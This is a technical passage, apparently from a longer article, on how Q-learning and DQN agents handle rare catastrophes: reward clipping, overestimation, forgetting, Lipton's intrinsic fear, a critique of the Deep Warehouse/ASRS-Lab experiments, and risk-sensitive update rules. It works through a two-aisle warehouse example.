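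The agent takes the route that hits workers because that route has fewer accidents. Better learning wouldn't help, since 0.99 is the correct expected value of the clipped rewards. Larger penalties wouldn't help either, because clipping turns any reward below −1 into −1.

Reward clipping can also produce the safe choice by luck. In the two-aisle example, clipping makes both deliveries worth 1, so aisle A has an expected value of 0.998, aisle B has a value of 1, and the agent takes aisle B. If aisle B took one step longer and the discount factor were 0.99, its value would fall to 0.99 and the agent would go back to aisle A.

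Reward clipping is easier to avoid than error clipping. Stable-Baselines3's DQN adds the reward to the target without clipping it, so rewards are clipped only if the designer adds clipping to the environment, for example by copying the standard Atari preprocessing.

### Overestimation from the max operator

The target in Q-learning uses the highest estimate among the next actions, which is likely to be too high when the estimates contain errors. Suppose ten aisles are each worth exactly 8, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The estimates are correct on average, but the highest is 9 unless all ten are too low, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Bootstrapping then passes the overestimate back to earlier states.

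Rare accidents make this worse, because almost every estimate is too high until an accident happens. Imagine ten aisles like aisle A, each with a true value of 8.99, and an agent that estimates each by averaging its trips. After 100 trips through each, about nine will have had no collision and still have an estimate of 10. The value of the junction therefore stays at 10 until all ten aisles have had a collision. If a separate route from the dock led to a safe aisle worth 9.5, the agent would ignore it until then, although a risk-neutral agent with correct values would take it.

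*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) showed that the DQN substantially overestimates values in some Atari games. The paper describes these games as a best case for Q-learning in some ways, because they are deterministic and the network is flexible enough to fit the values closely. It explains that uneven overestimation can lead to a worse policy, whereas overestimating every action's value by the same amount wouldn't change the ranking of actions. It also cites examples from 1993 in which the policy stayed suboptimal however long the agent learned.

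The remedy, *Double Q-learning*, uses two sets of estimates, one to select the best next action and the other to evaluate it. With ten aisles and two tables based on separate trips, the first table might select an aisle that has been lucky so far, but the second table's estimate for that aisle would be 8.99 on average. Double DQN adapts this to neural networks. The current network, with parameters $\theta$, selects the action, and the target network, with older parameters $\theta^-$, evaluates it:

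$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\!\left(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\right)$$

*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that Double DQN only partially removes the bias. The target network is an older copy of the current one, trained on much of the same experience, so the two tend to make the same errors. If no collision has happened in aisle A yet, both networks will overestimate the aisle's value. RLlib uses Double DQN by default, while Stable-Baselines3 uses the plain maximum. Even a perfect correction would only bring the estimate for aisle A back to 8.99, and a risk-neutral agent would still choose it over aisle B.

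### How a table can lose a warning

An agent can also return to a dangerous action because later experience has outweighed the accident. This can happen even with a table, if the learning rate is constant. With a rate of 0.1, a collision lowers the estimate for aisle A to −91, and after $n$ uneventful visits it has recovered to:

$$10 - 101 \times 0.9^n$$

The agent goes back to aisle A after 38 of these visits, or about 760 trips, and the cycle restarts at the next collision.

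In this case the cycle makes the agent too cautious. The cycle lasts about 1,800 trips on average, and the agent spends over 40% of it avoiding an aisle that has the higher expected value. The agent earns about 8.56 points per trip, while one with the correct values and the same exploration would earn about 8.94.

With a larger penalty, the cycle makes the agent too reckless. If the penalty for a collision were 1,000,000, aisle A would have an expected value of about −990, and no risk-neutral agent should use it. But the estimate recovers exponentially, so a penalty 1,000 times larger lengthens the recovery only from 38 visits to 103. The agent has a 90% chance of completing those visits without another collision and going back to preferring aisle A.

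### Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole

A table entry stays the same until the agent takes that action in that state again, but a DQN's estimate can change when the network trains on other states. In a paper first published in 2016 and revised in 2018, Lipton and colleagues built a simple game called Adventure Seeker to demonstrate this problem.

The player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The state is a single number $s$ between 0 and 1, the player's position, and each game starts at a random point between 0.25 and 0.75. The player can move left or right, so the action $a$ is −1 or 1, and the position changes by:

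$$s' = s + 0.01a + \eta$$

Here $\eta$ (eta) is random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward on each turn is $s$, so higher positions give larger rewards. The game ends if the player falls off either end.

A good policy moves right until the player passes some point short of the edge, then moves left. A player that starts in the middle and turns back at 0.8 earns about 0.8 points per turn once it gets there and almost never falls. One that always moves right falls after about 50 turns, with about 38 points. Avoiding the edge is therefore the best policy even for an agent that maximizes only its expected return.

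The DQN quickly learned to avoid the edge. But as training continued, it collapsed to a policy of moving right from every position, and it kept falling off periodically. Lipton and colleagues attribute the collapse to the shape of the reward, which increases all the way to the edge.

A similar pattern appeared in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. It fails if the pole falls to either side or the cart runs off either end of the screen. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

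Lipton and colleagues attribute the failure to the training data. Once the agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, it stops producing new examples of it. The old examples eventually leave the replay buffer, and the network's estimates for those states can then drift upwards uncorrected. Lipton and colleagues argue that large penalties can't solve this, because a penalty has no effect once its record is gone. Keeping every transition only delays the problem, because catastrophes become an ever smaller fraction of the samples.

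By default, Stable-Baselines3 stores a million transitions and RLlib stores 50,000. For a vehicle that makes ten decisions per second, that is about 28 hours of experience in Stable-Baselines3 and 83 minutes in RLlib. Stable-Baselines3 trains on 32 transitions after every four steps, so it draws each transition about eight times on average before deleting it. A collision therefore affects the network through about eight errors, each clipped by the Huber loss.

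Lipton and colleagues tried one obvious remedy, sampling catastrophes more often during training, and it did no better than the ordinary DQN. They don't report details, but they conclude that the agent needs a warning about both the catastrophe and the states that lead up to it. In Cart-Pole, for example, it is too late to recover by the last few moves before the pole falls.

### Recent work on forgetting

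Later experiments support the replay-buffer part of the explanation. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to park a car perpendicular to the kerb for 500,000 steps, then switched them to parking at a 25-degree angle. Two of the three agents quickly lost the first skill. The third, soft actor-critic, which learns Q-values from a replay buffer, kept it only while enough samples of it remained in the buffer. This experiment differs from Adventure Seeker, where the task never changes and the buffer loses the data because the agent improves.

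Changing how the network learns can slow forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation discourages changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), it reduced forgetting but didn't prevent it, and adjusting its settings made little difference. The paper warns that many methods with better reported results were tested only on simpler problems, such as classifying scrambled images of digits. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025), Lan, Vasan and Mahmood changed the function that each unit applies to its input, so that training on one state adjusts few of the parameters that other states depend on. With this change, agents that learn values forgot significantly less.

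Another approach is rehearsal, in which the network keeps training on stored examples of earlier tasks. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) studies a version for the DQN that penalises changes in the Q-values of those examples. It tests agents over several cycles of the same tasks, because forgetting that is hard to see in one cycle can grow over the next few. Safety tests might also need to run for a long time, since Lipton's DQN looked competent before it collapsed.

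There is also no settled way to measure forgetting. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that comparing Q-values before and after training works mainly when the environments have values of similar size, and favors comparing policies instead. The two-aisle example gives another reason to compare policies. If the estimate for aisle A rises from −91 to −50, the agent still avoids the aisle, but a much smaller rise from 7.9 to 8.1 sends it back in.

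### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy is to store information about danger outside the Q-network. Their method, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network, the fear model $F$, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of moves, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the agent adds the states within that radius to a "danger" buffer and the earlier states of the episode to a "safe" buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from the two buffers. Because catastrophes are infrequent, the agent can keep every danger state permanently.

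The agent then subtracts the fear model's output from the Q-learning target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

The fear factor $\lambda$ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty, which the designers phase in gradually. The agent receives the penalty whenever it enters a state that the fear model classifies as dangerous, even if no crash follows. This penalty comes several steps earlier than a penalty on the crash alone would.

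Changing the target could lower the agent's return, so Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much return it can lose. Suppose all rewards are between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy under the original rewards spends at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its time in danger states. The fear penalty then lowers that policy's average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ per step. Counting the penalty, the policy that is best under the penalized rewards earns at least as much, and removing the penalty can only raise its return. So its average reward under the original rewards is at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ below the best possible.

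This limit is useful only if good policies rarely go near danger. In Adventure Seeker, where $\lambda$ was 40, the loss is at most 0.04 per turn if the best policy spends 0.1% of its time in danger states. At 2.5%, the limit reaches 1, the highest possible reward, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem also doesn't limit the number of catastrophes. A second theorem shows that the loss due to errors in the fear model shrinks as the number of examples grows.

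The assumption fails in aisle A, because the risk-neutral policy goes through it on every trip. The fear model would also exaggerate the risk there. It trains on equal numbers of danger and safe states, so if aisle A makes up the same share of both buffers, the model's output for it is about 0.5, although the true probability of a collision is 0.001. A fear factor of just 2 would then be enough to make the agent choose aisle B. An operator might welcome this, but it means that the method changes the agent's attitude to risk as well as preventing forgetting.

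The method worked well in the two simple tasks. In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole with a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps, but others failed often because their fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves. With a radius of 20, the method did far better than the ordinary DQN.

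Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. Agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than the DQN in all three:

| Game | Reward compared with the DQN | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Higher | About the same |
| Asteroids | Higher | Fewer |
| Freeway | Much higher; the DQN scored zero | Not the main difference |

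In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. Over a few thousand episodes, the DQN's random exploration never got the chicken across. The fear penalty gave the agent something to learn from before its first success. This benefit comes from more frequent feedback, so it isn't evidence about forgetting.

The most informative result for safety comes from Seaquest, a game in which the agent controls a submarine, scores points by shooting fish, and loses a life by touching one or running out of oxygen. Intrinsic fear raised the score but didn't reduce the deaths. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found policies under which it had a strong incentive to trade lives for points. The fear penalty is only one term in the total that the agent maximizes, so the agent will accept the penalty whenever the expected gain is larger.

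Intrinsic fear also can't prevent the first accidents. It requires little prior knowledge, only the ability to recognise a catastrophe after it happens, but the danger buffer is empty until the first catastrophe. A Cart-Pole agent that has only dropped the pole has no examples of the cart running off the screen, so its fear model may not predict that danger.

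## What do the Deep Warehouse experiments show?

Deep Warehouse is a simulator in which agents learn to drive vehicles around an automated warehouse. Experiments in a closely related simulator, ASRS-Lab, and in several games suggest that agents fail less often during learning if they first practise in a model trained on recordings of an expert controller. The experiments don't show that the other agents failed because they were risk-neutral, since no comparison varied only the agents' attitude to risk.

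In a 2022 thesis, Andersen writes that traditional algorithms fail in Deep Warehouse when they have no experience of catastrophic states, citing a 2020 journal paper. Andersen also describes Q-learning as risk-neutral, so a reader could easily take those failures as evidence of the effects of risk-neutrality.

### Vehicles on a storage grid

*Towards Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Industry-near Environments* (Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo, 2019) introduced Deep Warehouse, a simulated warehouse, because training in a real one is slow and unsafe. The containers are stacked in a grid, and vehicles called taxis drive across the top to collect and deliver goods. On one processor core, the simulator runs about 1,000 times faster than a real system, so it can simulate a day of driving in about a minute and a half.

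The 2019 experiment used a 30-by-30 grid with 20 taxis, all following the same policy. It compared a DQN, a policy-gradient method called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and an agent that ran PPO inside a learned model of the warehouse. The score was the number of tasks completed in an episode. Over 12 trials of 150,000 steps, the agent with the learned model did best. Andersen and colleagues estimated that 300 packages would beat many hand-written controllers.

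This score does not measure safety. A policy that finished 310 tasks with 50 collisions would outscore one that finished 300 with none, unless the collisions slowed it down. Andersen and colleagues listed safety among the open questions, including how to keep an agent within defined safety boundaries and how it would react to a fire or a collision between vehicles.

Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo (2020) published the failure measurements a year later in *Towards safe reinforcement-learning in industrial grid-warehousing*, which presented ASRS-Lab, named after automated storage and retrieval systems. They called ASRS-Lab a new environment but cited the 2019 paper as its source, and its description matches Deep Warehouse's almost word for word, including the letters that label the taxis and delivery points. ASRS-Lab therefore seems to be Deep Warehouse under another name, or a close successor.

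In the fuller 2020 description, a taxi starts anywhere on the grid and is told to fetch goods from a particular cell. It gets a reward for reaching the cell, then an order to take the goods to a delivery point, and a large reward when it arrives. In the simpler control mode, the agent can speed up, slow down, or choose a direction, including the diagonals. In the harder mode, each control can take any value between 0 and 1. Andersen and colleagues say that every action carries a significant risk of hitting another taxi or the edge of the grid.

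Neither paper gives the size of the collision penalty, so, unlike in the two-aisle example, nobody can calculate the collision rate that a risk-neutral agent would accept in ASRS-Lab. It is therefore unclear which of the collisions a perfectly trained risk-neutral agent would also have had.

### Learning inside a dream of the warehouse

The 2020 method is called the Dreaming Variational Autoencoder (DVAE). A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input, such as an image of the grid, into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the original. The method uses this compression to learn how the warehouse behaves, and then trains a DQN on the model's predictions:

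1. An expert controller, meaning a conventional program with hand-written rules, drives the vehicles. The method records each state, action, reward and next state.
2. A predictive model learns from the recordings. It compresses each state and action, passes the recent sequence through a network with a memory, and predicts the next state and reward.
3. The DQN trains inside the model. It starts from a recorded state and chooses an action, the model predicts what would happen, and the DQN updates its Q-values from the prediction. The next prediction then starts from the predicted state.
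4. The agent gradually moves to the real environment, at a pace that depends on how often it enters catastrophic states. There it can replace the expert controller and continue learning.

In these experiments, the "real environment" was itself a simulator or a game. The design is meant to confine most early mistakes to the predictive model, where they harm nothing.

Andersen and colleagues write that the method needs no prior knowledge, although it can use knowledge of catastrophic states if given. But the recordings already contain such knowledge, because engineers who knew about collisions wrote the rules that make the expert controller drive safely. The method also treats every action that the expert didn't choose in a given state as unsafe, and relabels it as safe only if the expert chooses it on a later visit. If the expert always took aisle B, aisle A would start out labelled unsafe,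 even if it were safe and faster.

The recordings could also be too safe. If the expert never crashed, the model would have no examples of a crash or its penalty, and the DQN could drive through other vehicles in the dream without being penalized. Andersen and colleagues don't report how many collisions the recordings contained.

The paper's two accounts of the training loop also differ on how isolated the agent is from the real environment. In the step-by-step algorithm, each dream starts from a recorded state, but in the accompanying explanation, the agent first takes one action in the real environment and the dream continues from the result. Under the second version, an untrained agent would still act in the warehouse thousands of times.

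### The risk term

The method adds two terms that are meant to make the agent cautious. One of them uses a measure of risk:

$$\mathrm{Risk}(s,a) = w\,H(s,a) - (1-w)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[G]}{\max_{a'} |\mathbb{E}[G]|}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and $\mathbb{E}[G]$ is the action's expected return. Dividing by the largest absolute expected return in the state keeps the second part between −1 and 1. The weight $w$ sets the balance between the two parts. An action therefore counts as risky if it is unpredictable or has a low expected return.

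The agent then combines this risk with $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that its policy gives to the action:

$$U(s,a) = \alpha\,\mathrm{Risk}(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

In this formula $\alpha$ sets how much weight the agent gives to risk, and is not the learning rate. As printed, the formula favours riskier actions, because the plus sign raises their scores, although Andersen and colleagues say that it favours safe and conservative ones. Suppose a vehicle can choose between aisle A, aisle B and the door above the two-metre drop, where the reward is certain to be −1,000. With $\alpha$ at 0.99 and $w$ at 0.01, the door scores about 0.98 and the two aisles score about zero, so the vehicle drives through the door.

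An agent that followed this formula could hardly have failed less often as $\alpha$ rose, which is what the experiments found. The code probably subtracted the risk. But a minus sign wouldn't make the agent risk-averse in the usual sense either. For the two-aisle choice, with the correct expected returns of 8.99 and 8 and with $H$ as the entropy of each aisle's outcomes, the formula gives:

| Weight on entropy, $w$ | Risk of aisle A | Risk of aisle B | Aisle rated riskier |
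|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.990 | −0.881 | B |
| 0.3 | −0.698 | −0.623 | B |
| 0.5 | −0.496 | −0.445 | B |

Andersen and colleagues tested these three values of $w$. In each case, the formula rates aisle A, where the collisions happen, as less risky than the aisle without them, because aisle A has the higher expected return and its outcomes are almost always the same. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, so a collision contributes as much as an equally likely lost parcel. The formula would rate aisle A as riskier only if $w$ exceeded about 0.93.

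Andersen and colleagues describe $H$ as the entropy of the policy, not of the outcomes. In that case, $H$ measures how randomly the agent picks among its actions in a state. It is the same for every action, so it cancels out when actions are compared, and only expected return distinguishes a risky action from a safe one.

### The uncertainty term

The other addition uses the predictive model's error, which is half the squared difference between the predicted next state and the actual one, both in compressed form. Some researchers reward agents for large errors, an approach called curiosity, because surprising states are worth exploring. Andersen and colleagues instead want the agent to stay where the model predicts well, but the printed formula again adds the error to the score.

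They reason that a large error means the model knows little about an action, and that this suggests the action leads to a catastrophe. This is a reasonable precaution against model uncertainty, but it doesn't detect chance risk. In aisle A, a model that always predicts an uneventful trip is right 999 times in 1,000, so its average error can be small. The error could be much larger for a safe aisle that the expert never used. Harmless randomness, such as the movements of distant taxis, also raises the error.

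The agent also cannot calculate the error until it has taken the action and seen the result. The first time a vehicle takes a dangerous action, the warning comes too late, unless the agent has another way to estimate the error in advance. It cannot calculate the error inside the dream, because there is no actual next state to compare with the prediction.

The paper presents the method as a *constrained* decision process, in which the agent may consider only policies that satisfy a safety limit. In the equations, though, the single constraint becomes the error term in the score, so an agent could accept a large error if the rest of the score made up for it. The training target also replaces the reward with this combined score:

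$$y = U + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

If the rule is taken literally, the reward from the environment affects $U$ only through the expected return in the risk formula. It is unclear what quantity the network learns this way. Andersen and colleagues do not prove that it converges, and they acknowledge that their evidence for convergence is empirical.

### What the failure tests measured

Andersen and colleagues trained the DVAE with three settings of $\alpha$ and $w$, and compared it with PPO and a DQN. Each test ran for 1,000 episodes, and they averaged the results over 100 trials. They reported that failures fell consistently as the settings became more cautious, and that the method was significantly safer in most of the environments, but they showed the failure rates as graphs, without summary figures or statistical tests. They also found that the more cautious settings could slow learning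 or trap the agent in a mediocre policy.

These tests counted each negative reward as a "failure", so what a failure means depends on the environment. In ASRS-Lab, brushing the edge of the grid and hitting another taxi at full speed would each count as one failure. Mountain Car and Acrobot, two of the other environments tested, normally give a reward of −1 for every step until the agent succeeds. Neither task involves danger, so counting negative rewards there measures how slowly the agent succeeds.

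The three settings also make it hard to tell what reduced the failures. In each of them $w$ equals $1 - \alpha$, so the researchers never changed one without the other. Multiplying out the formulas gives the weight of each ingredient in the agent's score, leaving aside the question of signs:

| Setting | Expected return | Entropy | Policy's own preference | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.5$, $w = 0.5$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
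| $\alpha = 0.7$, $w = 0.3$ | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| $\alpha = 0.99$, $w = 0.01$ | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

As the settings become "safer", the weight on expected return nearly quadruples and the weight on entropy almost disappears. If the code subtracted the risk, the most cautious agent ranked actions almost entirely by expected return and model error, so it would have been close to a risk-neutral agent that avoids unfamiliar situations. Such an agent could well fail less often, because it makes fewer random moves and stays near what the expert did, but the improvement wouldn't come from giving rare disasters extra weight.

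Total reward was similar to that of the DQN and PPO, in a separate test on five environments that included ASRS-Lab with a 41 by 41 grid. That test ran for a million steps, after the DVAE had already trained for 2 million steps inside the predictive model. Each dream lasted 40 steps, so those 2 million steps needed only 50,000 from the real environment:

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{40} = 50{,}000$$

This is an advantage where every step in the warehouse is slow or dangerous, but the DVAE started the test with experience that the other agents lacked.

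The method was also unstable. In Deep Line Wars, a strategy game, the agents with $\alpha$ at 0.5 and 0.7 diverged (their learning broke down), and the researchers stopped them before a million steps. Andersen and colleagues call sensitivity to settings a significant issue and say they chose the three reported settings because they performed best. An operator who had to search for good settings in a real warehouse would have some accidents during the search.

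### How far ahead the model could see

A learned model protects the agent only if it predicts accidents correctly, and its predictions get worse with distance. Each step starts from the previous prediction, so the errors build up. For the 41 by 41 grid, Andersen and colleagues report the errors below. They describe the growth as exponential, but it follows the square of the horizon closely:

| Steps ahead | Reported error | 0.0043 × steps² |
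|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 25 | 2.98 | 2.69 |
| 50 | 10.50 | 10.75 |
| 75 | 25.06 | 24.19 |
| 100 | 43.02 | 43.00 |

The error grows more slowly than exponentially, because the factor by which it multiplies every 25 steps falls from 3.5 to 2.4 to 1.7 instead of staying constant. Longer dreams are therefore less inaccurate than the researchers' description suggests, though still poor. By their definition, an error of 32 means that a 32-by-32 block of pixels is wrong, so at 100 steps the model gets about 1,850 pixels wrong. That is more than the 1,681 cells in the grid, although the image may use several pixels for each cell.

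The 40-step dreams avoid the worst of this. At 40 steps, the fitted curve gives an error of about 7, or roughly 47 wrong pixels. Whether that matters for safety depends on which pixels are wrong. Errors at a delivery point in a far corner may do no harm, but errors that place an oncoming taxi one cell to the left of its true position can teach the agent that a fatal turn is safe. An average over the whole image can't distinguish between these cases, and the paper doesn't report how accurately the model predicted collisions.

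### Why the results don't isolate risk-neutrality

The DVAE agents differed from the DQN and PPO agents in at least three ways: they had an expert's recordings, they had practised inside a learned model, and they had the risk and uncertainty terms. Any of these could have reduced the failures. It is also unclear which version of DQN was used, because the paper calls the baseline Rainbow in one place and cites the original DQN in another.

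The experiments lack a control in which the DVAE agent has $\alpha$ set to zero; the lowest reported setting is 0.5. According to the paper, setting $\alpha$ to zero turns off the risk-directed exploration, and the same parameter multiplies the uncertainty term. The control agent would have the same recordings and practice but an ordinary reward and no extra terms, so it would show how much of the improvement came from the expert data.

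Comparing the three DVAE settings with one another is more informative, because all three agents had the recordings and the practice. The steady fall in failures suggests that the terms had some effect. But entropy, the term closest to ordinary risk aversion, had the least weight in the agent that failed least.

The similar rewards are also evidence against risk-neutrality as the main cause. If the ordinary agents had been accepting collisions in exchange for a higher average return, as in aisle A, they should have earned more than the cautious ones. They earned about the same, which fits better with the collisions being mistakes. This evidence is weak because the curves cover agents that were still learning and the researchers measured reward and failures in separate tests.

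The reasoning in the 2020 paper also points mostly to missing knowledge. Its main illustration is a small decision process in which an ordinary agent eventually takes a fatal action because it has no other way to discover the danger. The paper's stated aim is to mark out good and bad regions before the agent starts exploring. It also calls the usual objective risk-neutral and gives this as a reason to change it, but it proposes one combined remedy for the missing knowledge and the risk-neutral objective, and the experiments test only the combination.

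*Safer Reinforcement Learning for Agents in Industrial Grid-Warehousing* (Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo, 2020), a conference paper from the same year, reports a substantially lower risk of entering catastrophic states for a version called the Safer Dreaming Variational Autoencoder. This version combines a constraint, risk-directed exploration and "external knowledge", so the paper also doesn't separate the effect of prior knowledge from that of the other components.

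The results therefore give some support to the thesis's claim if it means that agents without prior experience of danger fail while they are gaining it. The DQN and PPO agents had to collide to learn about collisions, whereas the DVAE agents had a head start. The results don't suggest that a DQN with the same head start would have needed a different attitude to risk.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

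Researchers could separate the two causes by training four agents that differ only in their objective and their prior knowledge. Two would maximise the expected return, and two would maximise CVaR, the average return over the worst outcomes. One agent of each kind would start with no data, and the other with accurate knowledge of the hazards, perhaps from training in a copy of the simulator. All four would use the same network, rewards and exploration.

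The warehouse should contain two hazards, the door above the drop and a shortcut like aisle A. If the learning itself works well, the agents should behave as follows, leaving out accidents caused by random moves:

| Agent | Wrecks at the door | Collisions in the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, no prior knowledge | At least one, if it tries the door | About 1 in 1,000 trips, indefinitely |
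| Risk-neutral, accurate knowledge | None | About 1 in 1,000 trips, indefinitely |
| Risk-averse, no prior knowledge | At least one, if it tries the door | Usually one, then few or none |
| Risk-averse, accurate knowledge | None | None |

If both risk-neutral agents stopped taking the shortcut, the cause would be something other than risk-neutrality, such as a constant learning rate that makes them overreact to each collision.

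The researchers would need to count accidents during and after learning separately, and record whether each followed a random move or the agent's preferred action. They would also need a long final test with exploration switched off. Over 100,000 trips, an agent that always took the shortcut would have about 100 collisions, enough to distinguish it clearly from an agent with none. At 50 steps per trip, the test could take about five seconds at the speed Andersen and colleagues reported, a million steps per second on a high-performance computer.

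## Can the Q-learning update be made risk-sensitive?

Researchers have developed several risk-sensitive versions of Q-learning, and some change only one line of the update rule. The versions measure risk differently, so in the two-aisle example some take aisle B and others still take aisle A. The CVaR of the total return, which is the average over the worst outcomes, doesn't obey an ordinary Bellman equation, so an agent that uses it needs extra information in its state.

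Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate in proportion to the temporal-difference error, written $\delta$ (delta) here. Many risk-sensitive versions first pass the error through a function $u$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,u(\delta), \qquad \delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The estimate settles where the average of $u(\delta)$ is zero. If $u(\delta) = \delta$, that point is the mean. If $u$ magnifies negative errors, the estimate settles below the mean.

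### Planning for the worst outcome

The most cautious objective ignores probabilities altogether. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be a treacherous guide to decisions, and proposed "Q-hat-learning", which looks for the policy with the best worst case. Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware RL*, writes the update in terms of rewards:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\left\{Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right\}$$

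Each entry holds the lowest target so far. It can fall but never rise, so designers have to start it above any return the agent could earn. Suppose the entries for both aisles start at 20. Aisle B's entry drops to 8 after one trip. Aisle A's entry drops to 10 after an uneventful trip, then to −1,000 after the first collision, and stays there. The agent never returns to aisle A, whereas an ordinary Q-learning agent with a constant learning rate eventually does.

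After that collision, though, the agent would avoid aisle A even if the true rate were one in a billion. If aisle B also had any chance of a collision, both entries would eventually reach −1,000 and the agent couldn't tell the aisles apart. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, describe a grid where this happens because the agent sometimes slips, which gives every policy the same worst outcome. They also mention a softer criterion of Heger's, which ignores outcomes less likely than some cutoff. With a cutoff above 1 in 1,000, it ignores the collision in aisle A, and the aisle is worth 10 again.

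### Giving bad surprises more weight

Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, describe a milder rule that Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed in 2002:

$$u(\delta) = \begin{cases} (1-\kappa)\,\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0 \\ (1+\kappa)\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a number between −1 and 1, unrelated to the threshold in the Huber loss. When $\kappa$ is zero, the rule is ordinary Q-learning. Positive values make the agent risk-averse and negative values make it risk-seeking.

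With $\kappa$ at 0.5, a bad surprise counts three times as much as a good one of the same size. For aisle A, this has the same effect as tripling the odds of a collision. If $w = (1+\kappa)/(1-\kappa)$ is the relative weight of bad surprises, the estimate settles at:

$$q = \frac{9.99 - w}{0.999 + 0.001w}$$

| $\kappa$ | Weight of bad surprises, $w$ | Estimate for aisle A | Aisle the agent prefers |
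|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8.99 | A |
| 0.25 | 1.67 | 8.32 | A |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6.98 | B |
| 0.9 | 19 | −8.85 | B |
| 0.99 | 199 | −158 | B |

The agent switches at a $\kappa$ of about 0.33. With $\kappa$ at 0.5, it accepts a collision rate of up to 1 in 1,513, compared with 1 in 505 for a risk-neutral agent. Designers could set the same limit in ordinary Q-learning by raising the collision penalty from 1,000 to 3,016. With the weighting, they don't have to specify which states are catastrophic, but the agent also becomes more cautious about late deliveries.

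This estimate converges to an *expectile* of the target. Delage explains that expectiles are *elicitable*, meaning that each is the unique minimiser of some average loss, as the mean is for squared loss. An agent can therefore learn one from single samples. Cautious expectiles are also *coherent*, which means they satisfy four conditions for a sensible risk measure, one of which is that two risks combined are never worse than the sum of the two. No other risk measure is both elicitable and coherent. CVaR is coherent but not elicitable, so it needs a more complicated learning rule.

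When its values are stored in a table, this version of Q-learning converges under the usual conditions on the learning rates. Delage also describes a deep-learning version that only replaces squared error with an unequally weighted squared error. Making this change to a DQN would bring little benefit if errors were still clipped at 1. With clipping and $\kappa$ at 0.5, the estimate for aisle A would be about 9.997, and the agent would prefer aisle B only if $\kappa$ exceeded 0.998.

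The weighting also can't distinguish randomness in outcomes from errors in the network's estimates, so early in training it would make the agent pessimistic even about safe actions.

Shen and colleagues instead aimed to model how people decide. They proved convergence for a broad family of functions $u$ and found that risk-sensitive Q-learning matched people's choices in an investment task significantly better than ordinary Q-learning did. The functions that best describe people do not always penalize risk. According to prospect theory, a well-known account of human choice, people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose.

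### Exponential utility

Exponential utility makes each further loss count for more than the one before. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use it in the form of the *entropic risk measure*:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta[G] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta G}\right]$$

The result is the certain return that the agent values as much as the gamble. The *risk coefficient* $\beta$ (beta) sets how cautious the agent is. The measure approaches the mean as $\beta$ approaches zero, and the worst outcome as $\beta$ grows.

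With $\beta$ at 0.001, aisle A is worth:

$$-\frac{1}{0.001}\log\left(0.999\,e^{-0.01} + 0.001\,e^{1}\right) \approx 8.26$$

This is more than 8, so the agent takes aisle A. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the same calculation gives about −313, and the agent takes aisle B. The agent switches at about 0.00123, so a coefficient only slightly too small can leave it in the dangerous aisle. The right coefficient also depends on the scale of the rewards. If designers multiplied every reward by 10, they would have to divide $\beta$ by 10 to keep the same choices.

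For small coefficients, the measure is close to the mean minus a penalty of $\beta/2$ times the variance. (Shen and colleagues omit the factor of one half.) This approximation can be far off when disasters are rare. With a coefficient of 0.01, it gives 3.89 for aisle A, while the exact value is −313.

A suitable update uses:

$$u(\delta) = \frac{1 - e^{-\beta\delta}}{\beta}$$

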